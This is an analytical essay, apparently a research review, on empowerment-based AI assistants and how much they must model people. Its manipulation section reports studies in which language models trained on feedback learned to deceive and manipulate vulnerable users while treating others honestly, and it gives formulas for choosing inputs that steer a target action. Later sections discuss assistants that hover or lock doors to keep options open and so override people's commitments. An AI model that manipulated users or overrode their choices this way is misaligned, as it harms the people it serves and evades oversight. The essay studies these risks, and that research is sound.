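Most of the other methods need less information about the person than Harms's formula does, but all need a human model. The table lists them in rough order of how much information they need, with goal inference last for comparison.

| Method | What it must know about the person | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
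| Du and colleagues' grid assistant | The moves she can make and where they lead | How she chooses, what she wants |
| Salge and Polani's human empowerment | The same, plus what she can sense | How she chooses, what she wants |
| ESR, from Myers and colleagues | The actions she takes and the states that follow | Why she takes them, options she never uses |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues' foraging and tag agents | The exact probability of each of her actions in each situation | What she wants |
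| Empower, from Ellis and colleagues | How likely each next piece of her text is | The problem she is trying to solve |
| Heitzig and Potham's menus and confirmations | What she would do for each possible goal, and how often she would make a mistake | Which goal she has |
| Heitzig and Potham's commitments and social norms | The same, plus her habits and what she expects the robot and other people to do | Which goal she has |
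| Goal inference | What she would do for each possible goal, and how likely each goal is to begin with | Certainty about her goal at the start |

A simple goal-inference robot can work with less information about how a person thinks than Heitzig and Potham's robot, which also needs information about her habits and expectations.

### How little do they really assume?

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes ESR as working "without assuming a human model". This is right in a narrow sense, because ESR contains no formula for how people choose. But the summary of the algorithm lists the human's policy as its input, and if the person's habits change, the assistant has to relearn them.

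Myers and colleagues say that ESR helps a person reach the states she desires, rather than all states. They say that what it learns encodes "which states the human may want to reach given their current action". To do this, an assistant needs information about her desires, which ESR gets from her behaviour.

A lemma in the proof of their theorem similarly states that, over a long enough horizon, a person's actions carry no more information about the future than about her reward function. Like the theorem, the lemma fails for someone who picks doors almost at random, but it fits someone who chooses deliberately. Suppose that on each visit to the corridor she is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, and always walks straight to the one she wants. Her choice of door then carries 2 bits of information about where she will be and 2 bits about what she wants. If she wanted room C on every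 visit, both figures would be zero. For a person like this, increasing effective empowerment means creating situations in which her actions reveal her goals.

Heitzig and Potham say they assume only a model of how people behave given their goals and a structural understanding of how the world works. The behaviour model is a large assumption, since it also covers a person's habits and expectations. They suggest that a robot might estimate from observation how carefully a person is thinking, and they cite a study that classified mental workload from recordings of brain activity.

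It is also hard to see how a robot could learn this model from real people unless somebody finds out their goals. In a simulation, the programmer can assign a goal and record what happens. Recordings of real people rarely include their goals, so someone has to ask them or infer the goals from what they did. Heitzig and Potham expect to need mostly statistics about human goals in general, not data about any particular person. That would make the robot less dependent on a possibly mistaken model of the person it is helping, but the statistics would still be about what people want.

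To choose an action, the robot also has to predict what people will do next. Its behaviour model makes predictions only for a known goal, so the robot must take a weighted average over the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper includes this average in its equations. If the weights are always equal, the robot will predict a one-in-four chance that a person in the corridor goes to each room, even if she has gone to room C every day for a year. Anyone who wanted better predictions would be tempted to learn the weights from her behaviour.

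### Choosing which differences count

The grid assistant has no model of the person's behaviour, so it seems furthest from modelling preferences. But its designers still had to decide which states count as different.

Suppose a person can set ten light switches and choose between two careers. If the assistant's description of the world records both, the switches give her 10 bits and the careers 1 bit. An assistant that could save either two of the switches or the choice of career would save the switches. A designer could prevent this by recording only whether the room is bright enough to read in, which would make all ten switches worth 1 bit, or by leaving the lights out of the description, which would make them worth nothing. Both changes are sensible only because the designer knows that people care more about their careers than about their lights.

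Any description f that groups states together can lower a person's measured influence or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it:

```
I(A; f(S′)) ≤ I(A; S′)
```

Whoever chooses f decides which of the person's abilities count. If f recorded only how much she would like each result, f would be a preference model.

Du and colleagues made such choices. In the grid, they counted where the person and the blocks ended up. In Lunar Lander, they measured the spread of the lander's final positions and ignored its speed and tilt, although the copilot had readings of both. A lander that reaches a spot upright therefore counts the same as one that reaches it upside down.

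ESR learns its own way of representing states, but its designers still choose what the assistant can observe. From those observations, its networks learn whatever helps them match a moment to what came next. A lamp the person often switches on might help with that as much as a change of career.

Adding detail to a description can also affect empowerment and goal-attainment power differently. Suppose the second career comes with one of eight desks, and the description now records which one. The table shows the results if every end state counts as a possible goal, the person makes no mistakes, and there is no discounting.

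| What the description records | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Career only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Career and desk, with the desk assigned at random | 1 bit | 0.17 bits |
| Career and desk, with the desk chosen by her | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

If an employer assigns the desks at random, she has a one in eight chance of getting any particular desk. Each desk adds 1/64 to the sum inside the logarithm, so all eight add 1/8, whereas the second career by itself added 1. Her power appears to fall by more than 80%, although only the description has changed. Empowerment correctly ignores the random desks, but when she can choose her desk, it rises just as much as goal-attainment power does.

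Heitzig and Potham recognise this weakness in their 2025 paper. They advise against treating single states as goals, partly because the resulting list of goals would work badly when the world model became more detailed. The 2026 paper nevertheless suggests using single states as goals.

### Choosing how far ahead to look and which goals to include

Every method also needs a horizon, which in Du and colleagues' method is a number of steps that the designer sets. With a ten-minute horizon, choosing one career instead of another may not change anything the assistant records. The choice would then be worth 0 bits, while the ten switches would still be worth 10.

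Heitzig and Potham use a discount instead, and they note that a stronger one shifts the focus to goals a person can attain soon. At a discount factor of 0.99 and ζ = 2, a goal that she is certain to attain in one step adds 0.98 to the sum. A goal that takes 100 steps adds 0.13, and one that takes 1,000 steps adds about two billionths. If each step is a day, the robot would give almost no weight to her ability to complete a three-year course. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 would raise the 1,000-step goal's contribution to 0.82. A designer who chooses the discount factor is therefore deciding how much long-term plans matter.

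The list of goals raises the same question more directly. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive it from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. Such a list would probably include most careers and leave out most combinations of light switches, because the models have learned from text in which people describe what they care about. The list is then a crude model of the preferences of people in general, in which each goal has either full weight or none. It might leave out someone's unusual goal, which is the problem Bobu and colleagues described for goal inference.

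Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing of these choices. They warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate world model or set of goals, and they are particularly concerned about the model of human behaviour.

### One step from goal inference

As in the corridor, a robot with a goal-conditioned behaviour model needs only a prior and Bayes' rule to start inferring a goal, and it can soon be almost certain. Suppose a person goes left 90% of the time if she wants A and 20% of the time if she wants B. If the robot begins by treating A and B as equally likely, then after one left turn

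```
P(A | left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82
```

After n left turns, the probability of A is 0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ), which is 95% after two turns and 99% after three. The turns are the only new facts about her that the robot needs.

Heitzig and Potham avoid relying on goal inference partly because people's goals change. In this example, that makes little difference. Even with a 10% chance before each later turn that she had switched to the other goal, three left turns would make A 96% likely. Goals that lead to the same behaviour are a more serious obstacle. If she would also go left 90% of the time when she wanted C, no number of left turns could show whether she wanted A or C.

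Heitzig and Potham's behaviour model would allow this calculation, but their robot never uses what a person has done to change the weight it gives to each of her goals.

A capability model alone can't be used to infer a person's goal, because the moves available to her are the same whatever she wants. Adding one assumption about how people choose, along with a prior over goals, is enough to make the inference possible. For example, the simulated person in Du and colleagues' grid heads straight for her goal. A program that assumes this and knows which squares she can enter could work out the shortest routes to every possible goal and predict her next step for each one.

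Training can also encourage this kind of inference without anyone programming it, as with the Lunar Lander copilots.

### Does predicting code mean inferring intent?

Ellis and colleagues say that Empower makes no assumptions about the programmer's goal and doesn't try to infer it. But even without the programming problem, the language model that judges predictability sees the code written so far, which is often good evidence of what the program is for. For example, a function called "is_prime" suggests that the program checks whether numbers are prime.

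The rules of probability connect the two kinds of prediction:

```
P(next line | code so far) = Σ P(next line | purpose, code so far) · P(purpose | code so far),
                             summed over possible purposes
```

The last factor is what a goal-inference system would calculate. Suppose the code so far fits two purposes equally well, and each purpose makes a different next line 90% likely and rules out the other line. Each line is then 45% likely. In the tests with simulated programmers, the threshold was about 80%, so the training example would stop before this line. If a comment in the code made one purpose 95% likely, its line would be about 86% likely, and the example would include it. Training on such examples teaches the assistant to continue when the purpose is clear and stop when it is not, as a cautious goal-inference assistant would.

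This does not prove that the language model represents purposes separately, because the equation holds for any consistent set of probabilities. Much predictable code, such as closing brackets and standard imports, reveals almost nothing about what a program is for. But when the next line depends on the program's purpose, a model that ignores evidence about that purpose will predict the line less well. Predictions of a programmer's next lines therefore encode her intent to the extent that it affects those lines.

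This may matter more if people use the method for more than code completion. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an assistant could recognise when a user's next action is predictable and take it for her. A person's next action in an application may well depend more on what she is trying to do than the end of a line of code does.

### Moving between empowerment and goal inference

Ellis and colleagues themselves classify empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, with empowerment as a proxy for the person's reward. Heitzig and Potham describe a continuous range between the two approaches. Their measure of power gives every possible goal equal weight. A robot that learned how likely a person was to have each goal could use those probabilities as weights instead:

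```
weighted power = log₂ Σ p(g) · C(s, g)^ζ,   summed over all possible goals g
```

If each of k goals has probability 1/k, the result is the original measure minus log₂ k, so both rank situations in the same order. If one goal has probability 1, the others have no effect, and the robot tries only to make the person as able as possible to reach that goal.

Suppose four closed doors lead to four rooms, and the robot has time to open either C alone or both A and B. If it weights the rooms equally, it opens A and B, because this lets the person into two rooms instead of one. If it instead weights each room by how likely she is to want it, and the other three rooms are equally likely, it does better to open C once the probability that she wants C exceeds 40%. Say she turns left 90% of the time when she wants C and 20% of the time when she wants any other room. A single left turn then raises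 the probability of C from 25% to 60%, so the robot opens C.

Heitzig and Potham suggest adjusting how fast the robot learns and unlearns these probabilities. Slower learning only delays the change. If the robot treated each turn as a fifth of the evidence it provides, it would prefer C after three left turns instead of one, and would still eventually become almost certain.

Unlearning can prevent that certainty. For example, the robot could update fully on each turn she makes, then move every probability halfway back to 25%. However many times she turned left, the probability of C would not rise above about 55% and each of the other rooms would keep at least 15%, so the robot would favour C but still take the others into account.

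The weighted measure loses some of its theoretical support. Heitzig and Potham derived their formula partly from the axiom that relabelling the goals must not change a person's power. Unequal weights break that axiom because they make being able to attain a likely goal count for more than being able to attain an unlikely one.

They also mention a way to combine the approaches without blending them. The robot could infer what its principal wants and help with that, but only through actions that it doesn't expect to reduce people's combined power in the long run. This limit would give equal weight to all the goals people might have. It would not fully protect the principal, since gains in other people's power could offset a loss in hers.

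A robot in an assistance game also begins with many possible goals, so uncertainty about goals doesn't by itself distinguish empowerment from goal inference. Two robots could have the same goal-conditioned model of a person, give her goals the same weights at first, and watch her make the same left turns. If the first robot inferred her goals, it would soon devote nearly all its help to room C, while a second robot that measured her power would continue to give every room the same weight. The second robot would help her less than the first if she did want C, but more if the first robot was wrong.

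The second robot leaves out only one thing, which is that it doesn't commit to a single estimate of what she wants. The grid assistant leaves out more because it doesn't model how she chooses, but its designers still decided which results count as different and how far ahead to look. The omission in the robot with a goal-conditioned model depends on how its program uses the model, and a programmer could reverse it by adding Bayes' rule.

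## Is a model of human perception and action enough to manipulate someone?

Some ways of changing what people do don't require knowing what they want. They need only the kinds of human model that empowerment-based assistants already contain, so leaving out a person's preferences does not by itself prevent an assistant from manipulating her. Other methods do use this knowledge, and confidence tricksters often begin by finding out what their victims hope for. Whether the objective would reward an assistant for manipulating people is a separate question.

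### Manipulation, coercion and persuasion

Researchers have no agreed definition of manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that existing definitions draw on four properties: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would earn it more reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning towards some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. Under one definition, it causes harm if the person would have been better off had it not acted.

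Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Carroll and colleagues call an attempt to influence someone persuasion if she knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if she knows but doesn't assent. A coercer typically leaves someone only one acceptable choice and relies on her judgement to take it. Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the deceiver deliberately gives someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. It doesn't require lies, since you could keep somebody off a plane by telling her about real crashes.

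These properties do not give a clear test for manipulation. Changing the default on an organ donor form changes how many people register, largely through inertia, and people can reasonably disagree about whether this harms anyone. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. For example, someone who recognises a guilt trip may still give in to it.

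Manipulation here means steering a person's choices in ways that bypass or mislead her own judgement, even if the steering does her good. This definition is based on how a system influences people rather than on its incentive or intent, because what the system has to know depends on the means it uses.

### Locked doors and false signs

An operator who wants the person in the corridor to end up in room B needs very little information about her. A capability model lists the doors she can fit through, so the operator can have the robot lock all of them except the door to B. If she has to go somewhere, she will go into B, even if she would have preferred another room. This is coercion, and she will probably notice that the other doors are locked.

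Prices give the operator less certain control. If the person has £10 and the robot charges £20 for each of the other doors, she can't use them, and a capability model is enough to predict that. If the robot charges £5, the result depends on how much she cares which room she enters, which a capability model doesn't include.

The operator could also conceal some of the options. Carroll and colleagues say that a search engine can exert coercive power over people who rely on it by hiding results to serve its own objective. But this looks closer to manipulation by their own test of awareness, because someone who doesn't know a result is missing can't object. So a capability model can be enough to manipulate a person who depends on the system to learn her options.

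With a model of what she perceives, the operator can do this even when she looks for herself. If he knows she can't see past a screen, he can put it in front of three doors, with much the same effect as locking them. False signs are harder to use. If he swaps the signs on B and C, she will go to B when she is looking for C, and to C when she is looking for B. He can send her to the wrong door without knowing what she wants, but to choose where she ends up, he has to predict which sign she will follow.

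Some experiments have altered what people perceive without any obvious falsehood. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a computer misidentify it, for instance by mistaking a school bus for an ostrich. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether such changes also affect people. They designed the changes using vision programs whose workings they knew, and adapted the method to match the first stage of human vision. Changes that fooled many different programs also influenced how people classified images they saw only briefly.

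In 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* confirmed that subtle changes to an image can shift human judgements, though they shift machine judgements far more. It did not test whether anyone could exploit this in practice. The method uses information about how images look to a viewer, but not about what the viewer wants.

Similarities between human and machine vision can also be weaker than they first appear. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) re-examined a claim that people can tell which labels a network will give to strange images. In one case, the network confidently gave the label "volcano" to an image containing a fluorescent orange curve. That label was a much less obvious choice when the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which share the same feature. With controls like this, agreement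 between people and networks was weak and close to chance. Elsayed and colleagues measured a different effect, but this result is a reason not to treat a vision program as a reliable model of human sight.

Misreading a picture is also very different from making a bad decision. But a system that controls someone's screen doesn't need to alter pixels subtly, because it can show her something false.

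### Choosing whatever makes the action most likely

An operator who can change a person's situation can use a behaviour model in reverse, to find the situation that makes a chosen action most likely:

```
x* = the x that maximizes P(target action | x, what she has done so far)
```

Here x is anything the system controls, such as a message, a price or the order of a list, and the operator picks the target action. Suppose the target is entering room B, and the model predicts that the person will do so 30% of the time by default, 45% if the door is ajar, and 60% if music is playing inside. The operator plays the music. He doesn't need to know whether she would enter to enjoy the music or to complain about it, and her goal does not appear in the formula.

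Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, did almost exactly this calculation. Their participants made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each participant saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature of the case had contributed to the recommendation. For each of four tasks, Li and Yin recorded decisions from 42 to 80 people and trained a small neural network to predict them. The networks correctly predicted between 65% and 79% of the decisions not used in training.

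A program then adjusted the scores in each explanation to make the network predict a target decision. The altered explanation still had to support the AI's recommendation. In the first test, the targets were discriminatory. In the income task, for example, the target was "above $50,000" for every man and "below" for every woman. New participants who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions in three of the four tasks, though in each case on only one of two measures of fairness. They rated the explanations about as transparent and useful as other participants rated genuine ones, although some may still have noticed something odd.

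Li and Yin also used the method with the best available estimate of the right answer as the target, and people's accuracy improved in three of the tasks. These explanations still misreported the AI's reasons, so this was manipulation too, even though it helped. Both tests used the same behaviour model, and only the targets differed.

### Steering a series of choices

People learn from what happens to them, so an operator can also plan several steps ahead. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) had already shown this in simple tasks. In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent each time a smiley face appeared. Before every choice, a program called the adversary set whether each square would pay. It was designed to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each.

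Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The adversary was then trained against this network, because training it on real people would have taken too long. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if equal numbers of rewards had led to equal numbers of choices.

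The adversary achieved this largely by wasting the other square's rewards. Suppose it places the target's 25 rewards at moments when a person is 70% likely to choose the target, and the other square's 25 at moments when she is 10% likely to choose it. On average, she will find 17.5 rewards on the target and 2.5 on the other square, and will understandably conclude that the target is more rewarding. In simulations, the adversary also exploited players who tended to return to the target after one disappointing try elsewhere, by putting a reward on the other square just after they left it.

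The manipulation took a fairly exact model of human habits. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm, then tested it on the network that imitated people. The network chose the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% when it faced the adversary trained on human data.

The other experiments used the same approach. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about how the current player was doing. People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

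In another experiment, people received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some to a program. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the program chose how much to return. An adversary trained to make as much money as possible returned generous amounts early on, cut them once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained with the same model of people to equalize the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them.

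The task with two squares came from an academic competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The competition was meant to find out whether quantitative models of choice steer people better than general psychological principles do. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winning algorithm, which relied on a psychological principle, in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They thought people like regular patterns, so their program rewarded choices of the target at regular intervals that slowly lengthened. Whenever a participant tried the other side, the pattern stopped, and it resumed only when she committed to the target again.

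Across all the entries, 3,521 people took part. Those who played against the winning algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time, about the same rate Dezfouli and colleagues achieved with a neural network, although the participants were different. One good generalisation about people may therefore steer them as well as a detailed model fitted to hundreds of them, at least in a task this simple. The steering also cost people a little money. Participants who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6, a difference of about three cents.

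More detailed models could still help an operator decide whom to target. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) fitted very small neural networks to behaviour in the two-choice and key-pressing tasks. People's behaviour before any steering predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60, and 36% resisted. George and colleagues also propose that an auditor could protect users by fitting such a model to each user's records and looking for behaviour that had drifted outside the normal range.

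### The participants' goals were already known

None of these calculations has a variable for what the participants wanted, but the experimenters had already settled that by choosing the rewards. They paid people for smiley faces, so nearly everyone presumably wanted them, and the adversary could use them as bait. Li and Yin offered a bonus for accuracy, so their participants had a reason to take the explanations seriously. An adversary that didn't know what people would count as a reward would have a much harder time steering them.

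A behaviour model could learn something about what people want from data, just as a model that predicts a programmer's next line picks up clues to her purpose. The experiments therefore show that an operator can manipulate people without a preference model, but not that he can do it without any information about what they want.

A behaviour model is also limited by its training data. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that an adversary may push people into situations unlike any in that data, where the model predicts poorly. Their adversaries did slightly worse against people than against the network trained to imitate people.

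### Manipulation without an explicit model

The adversaries in these experiments had a separate network that predicted people, but a system can also learn to manipulate by trial and error without one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of getting approval, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

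Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation and rate a manipulative reply 1, while the others rate it 0.2. Both groups give an honest reply an average rating of 0.7. Manipulating everyone would produce an average rating of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.22. Manipulating only the vulnerable users and being honest with the rest would produce 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.7, or 0.706. Training therefore favours the targeted strategy, but a company that watched the average rating would see it rise by less than one percentage point.

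Williams and Carroll used simulated users, so their results are better evidence about what this kind of training encourages than about how easily real people would be manipulated. The results also don't show that a model can manipulate people without knowing anything about them. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and one that picks out vulnerable users must be responding to some sign of vulnerability in what they write, even though its designers never built a component to represent it.

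Language models may not need further training to manipulate people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from her. It cites experiments by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives could steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that one likely source of this ability is the text these models learn to imitate, which includes novels and contains plenty of manipulation.

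### Does lasting influence depend on beliefs and values?

Most of the effects measured so far are small, and the stakes were low. The adversary in the key-pressing task caused about two extra errors in 350 trials. Outside the laboratory, defaults and other nudges have often had less effect than hoped. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect of nudges, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, was 0.04 standard deviations and not clearly different from zero.

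Manipulating someone into more than a misplaced click might require understanding what they believe and value. The best current evidence on this comes from a study of persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed a British policy issue in writing with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

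Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. They had picked the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching narrowed the gap only a little, even though the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

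This was mostly persuasion in Carroll and colleagues' sense, since participants could presumably see that someone was arguing with them. It was less open because nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. Some of the claims were also false, and participants were bad at spotting them. The proportion of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

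The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed it to persuade by giving information, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

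Attention to values did not obviously help the human persuaders. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. However, the persuaders chose their own approaches, so this is weak evidence about how persuasive someone could be using a good model of a person's values.

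The study doesn't isolate which knowledge about people makes an AI persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may raise the chance that the listener is receptive to one of them. If so, an AI that doesn't know which claim will persuade someone can compensate by making 37 claims. But the AI could also read each reply and adapt to it, and the researchers didn't measure how much it inferred about people's beliefs and values.

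Most of the effect did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. This fits the view that lasting influence takes more than a stream of information, but doesn't test it, because no group of participants talked to an AI that had a model of their values. Participants also had only one conversation per issue in a study, whereas many people now talk to an AI every day.

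Manipulation can do damage even if its effect doesn't last. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity still had the first donation. A signed contract or a password given to a stranger would also remain after the persuasion wore off.

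### How much is enough?

A model of what someone can do is enough to coerce her or deny her options. It is enough to manipulate her only if she relies on the system to tell her what her options are. Adding a model of how she perceives things lets an operator hide things from her or mislead her about them even when she checks for herself, though he can't always control what she does as a result.

An operator who controls the situation can use a behaviour model alone to get people to take a particular action more often, if their aims in that situation are fairly predictable. The experiments show this directly, sometimes with quite crude models. There is much less evidence about lasting changes of mind. Nobody has shown that a behaviour model is enough to produce them, and the persuasion study did not test whether adding a preference model would help.

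On this scale, Du and colleagues' grid assistant is at the weak end. It could wall a person in, but it couldn't predict which of two open squares she would step into. Myers and colleagues' ESR is much closer to the experimental adversaries, because its network φ′ already predicts what tends to follow each of the robot's actions, given how the person usually behaves. An operator with a particular outcome in mind could use it to pick the robot's next action:

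```
a_R* = the a_R that maximizes φ′(s, a_R) · ψ(target state)
```

To the extent that the network's predictions are accurate, this is the action most likely to lead to that outcome. The operator would not have to train anything new or find out what she wanted.

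## Will an assistant that values a person's options let them give options up?

People reach most goals by closing off alternatives. Someone who spends her savings on a house can't also spend them on a business, and a surgeon has usually given up the chance to be a concert pianist. An assistant that tries to keep a person's options open may therefore get in her way when she wants to commit to one.

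Suppose she is in a corridor with eight open doors, each of which locks behind her for good. In the corridor, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. Once she enters a room, she has 0. An assistant that adds up her empowerment over time gains another 3 bits, less any discount, for every step she stays where she is:

```
total if she stays n steps = 3 · (1 + γ + γ² + ... + γⁿ⁻¹) = 3 · (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)
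```

At γ = 0.99, the total is 3 bits if she stays one step, about 29 bits if she stays ten, and 300 bits if she never leaves. Discounting makes later steps count for less, but each extra step still adds to the total, so the assistant does best if she never chooses.

Like POWER, this total can give the assistant credit for options that it will never let her use.

### The copilot that would not land

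The Lunar Lander copilot had this problem and hovered when its variance bonus had too much weight. A hovering lander can go in many directions, while one that has landed has presumably finished moving. The simulated flights used to calculate the bonus also left out the copilot's own interference, so it earned the bonus even if it would have stopped the player from flying to the places those flights reached.

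Du and colleagues tried empowerment weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots before settling on 0.001. They acknowledge that an assistant that optimizes mainly for empowerment can prevent landing altogether.

The weight matters so much because the copilot gets the reward for landing only once but can collect the bonus on every step. Suppose landing is worth 100 points, hovering scores 50 more per step than standing on the ground, and 400 steps remain. At a weight of 0.001, hovering until time runs out earns an extra 0.001 × 50 × 400 = 20 points, so the copilot should land, but at 0.01 it earns an extra 200 points, so the copilot should hover.

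The researchers knew that players wanted to land, so they could find a good weight by counting landings. An assistant that knew nothing about the player's goal could not check its weight this way.

### Does a longer view solve the problem?

In an online essay, Jacob Cannell argues that empowering people is almost all a safe AI needs to do. Nearly every long-term goal requires the same things, such as life, health, wealth and knowledge. People's values also change, so errors in a detailed model of them would grow over time. Empowerment would instead help people pursue whatever they came to want. Cannell accepts that an AI concerned only with long-term empowerment would always prefer saving to spending, and suggests it could use a learned model of human values for short-term decisions.

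Stephen Zhao considered researching human empowerment but decided against it, partly because people don't always want as much power as possible. He gives the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. At some point, he argues, people want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences. He cites the hovering copilot as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximize.

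Cannell replied that the copilot just had the wrong setting, as most machine-learning systems do at some point, and that the game was too short to be a fair test. If the lander had limited fuel and its pilot had years of work to do on the surface, landing safely would be the most empowering plan. He also thinks many apparent sacrifices trade one kind of power for another. The tourists, for example, come home with new knowledge and a story that may impress their friends.

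He is probably right about the lander. Looking further ahead helps whenever using one option leads to others later. But it doesn't help in the corridor, where every room is a dead end however far ahead the assistant looks. Zhao adds that choosing the horizon is hard, because an AI that looks too far ahead will never let people spend their money.

Cannell's argument also explains what an AI should help people acquire much better than it explains when the AI should let them use what they have acquired. Someone who wants room C and someone who wants room D both benefit from having the doors open. Once the doors are open, they need to go different ways, and no single plan suits them both. Under Cannell's suggestion for short-term decisions, the AI could work out when to let them go, but it would do so using an added preference model.

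The hardest case in the discussion was a person who decides to die after 500 eventful years. Cannell expects that an AI devoted solely to her empowerment would oppose this, and he thinks a fully aligned AI would prevent suicide too. He imagines Bob, a contented man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a benign tumour in his brain. Bob would have wanted the AI to prevent this, and even afterwards he would probably accept a cure for his suffering if one existed.

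Another commenter objected that people would still need AI to be corrigible if she had to overpower it or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want. Cannell answered that she wouldn't have to negotiate, because an AI that aims to empower her aims to give her more choice. Zhao pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and said he considers it the moral choice in some situations.

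Bob's case is a good argument for treating an illness that distorts someone's judgement. But the argument depends on what Bob wanted before the accident and what he would want if he were well, and a measure of empowerment includes neither. The case also has little bearing on a healthy person who gives away her savings or takes a religious vow. An AI that maximized her empowerment would have a reason to resist these decisions too, since it would object to any loss of power, not just a total one.

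### Counting only the choices people make

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares a good assistant to a good parent, who empowers a child to make "impactful decisions" instead of prescribing the best outcome. Many such decisions are hard to undo, and the paper's measure, effective empowerment, handles them better than the maximum does. If the person in the corridor is equally likely to enter any of the eight rooms, her choice carries 3 bits of information about her future. While the assistant keeps the doors locked, her actions carry none, so the assistant gains nothing by making her wait. It does best to let her choose soon, because later steps count for less.

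The assistant may still have a reason to limit which rooms she can choose. Suppose seven rooms are dead ends, while the eighth leads to two more corridors, one after the other, each with eight doors that lock behind her. Ignoring the discount, leaving every door open gives her 3 bits for the first choice and a one-in-eight chance of 6 more, an average of 3.75 bits. If the assistant locks the seven dead ends, she must enter the eighth room and gets 6 bits from the choices beyond it. The assistant therefore locks them, even if she wanted to spend her life in one of them.

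A couple deciding whether to have a child could face a similar problem. A child may make their days more predictable, which would lower their effective empowerment, or give them decades of influence over another person's life, which might raise it. An assistant would favour whichever choice it expected to give the couple's actions more influence, which might not be the one they wanted. Myers and colleagues claim a link between empowerment and reward, but the proof doesn't work when a choice has permanent effects, as this one does.

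### Power that a person has to be able to use

Ngo's counterfactual definition of power and Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power both remove the robot's incentive to refuse forever. Under either definition, if the robot will never open the eight doors, the person's measured power falls instead of staying at 3 bits, so the robot should eventually obey.

"Eventually" could still be a long time, because the robot also values her future power. For one person, with the parameters that control aversion to inequality and uncertainty set to 1, the robot's long-term score is

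```
score = −log₂ ( 2^(−I₀) + γ_r · 2^(−I₁) + γ_r² · 2^(−I₂) + ... )
```

Here I₀ is her power now, I₁ is her power one step from now, and so on. The number γ_r sets how much the robot values her later power.

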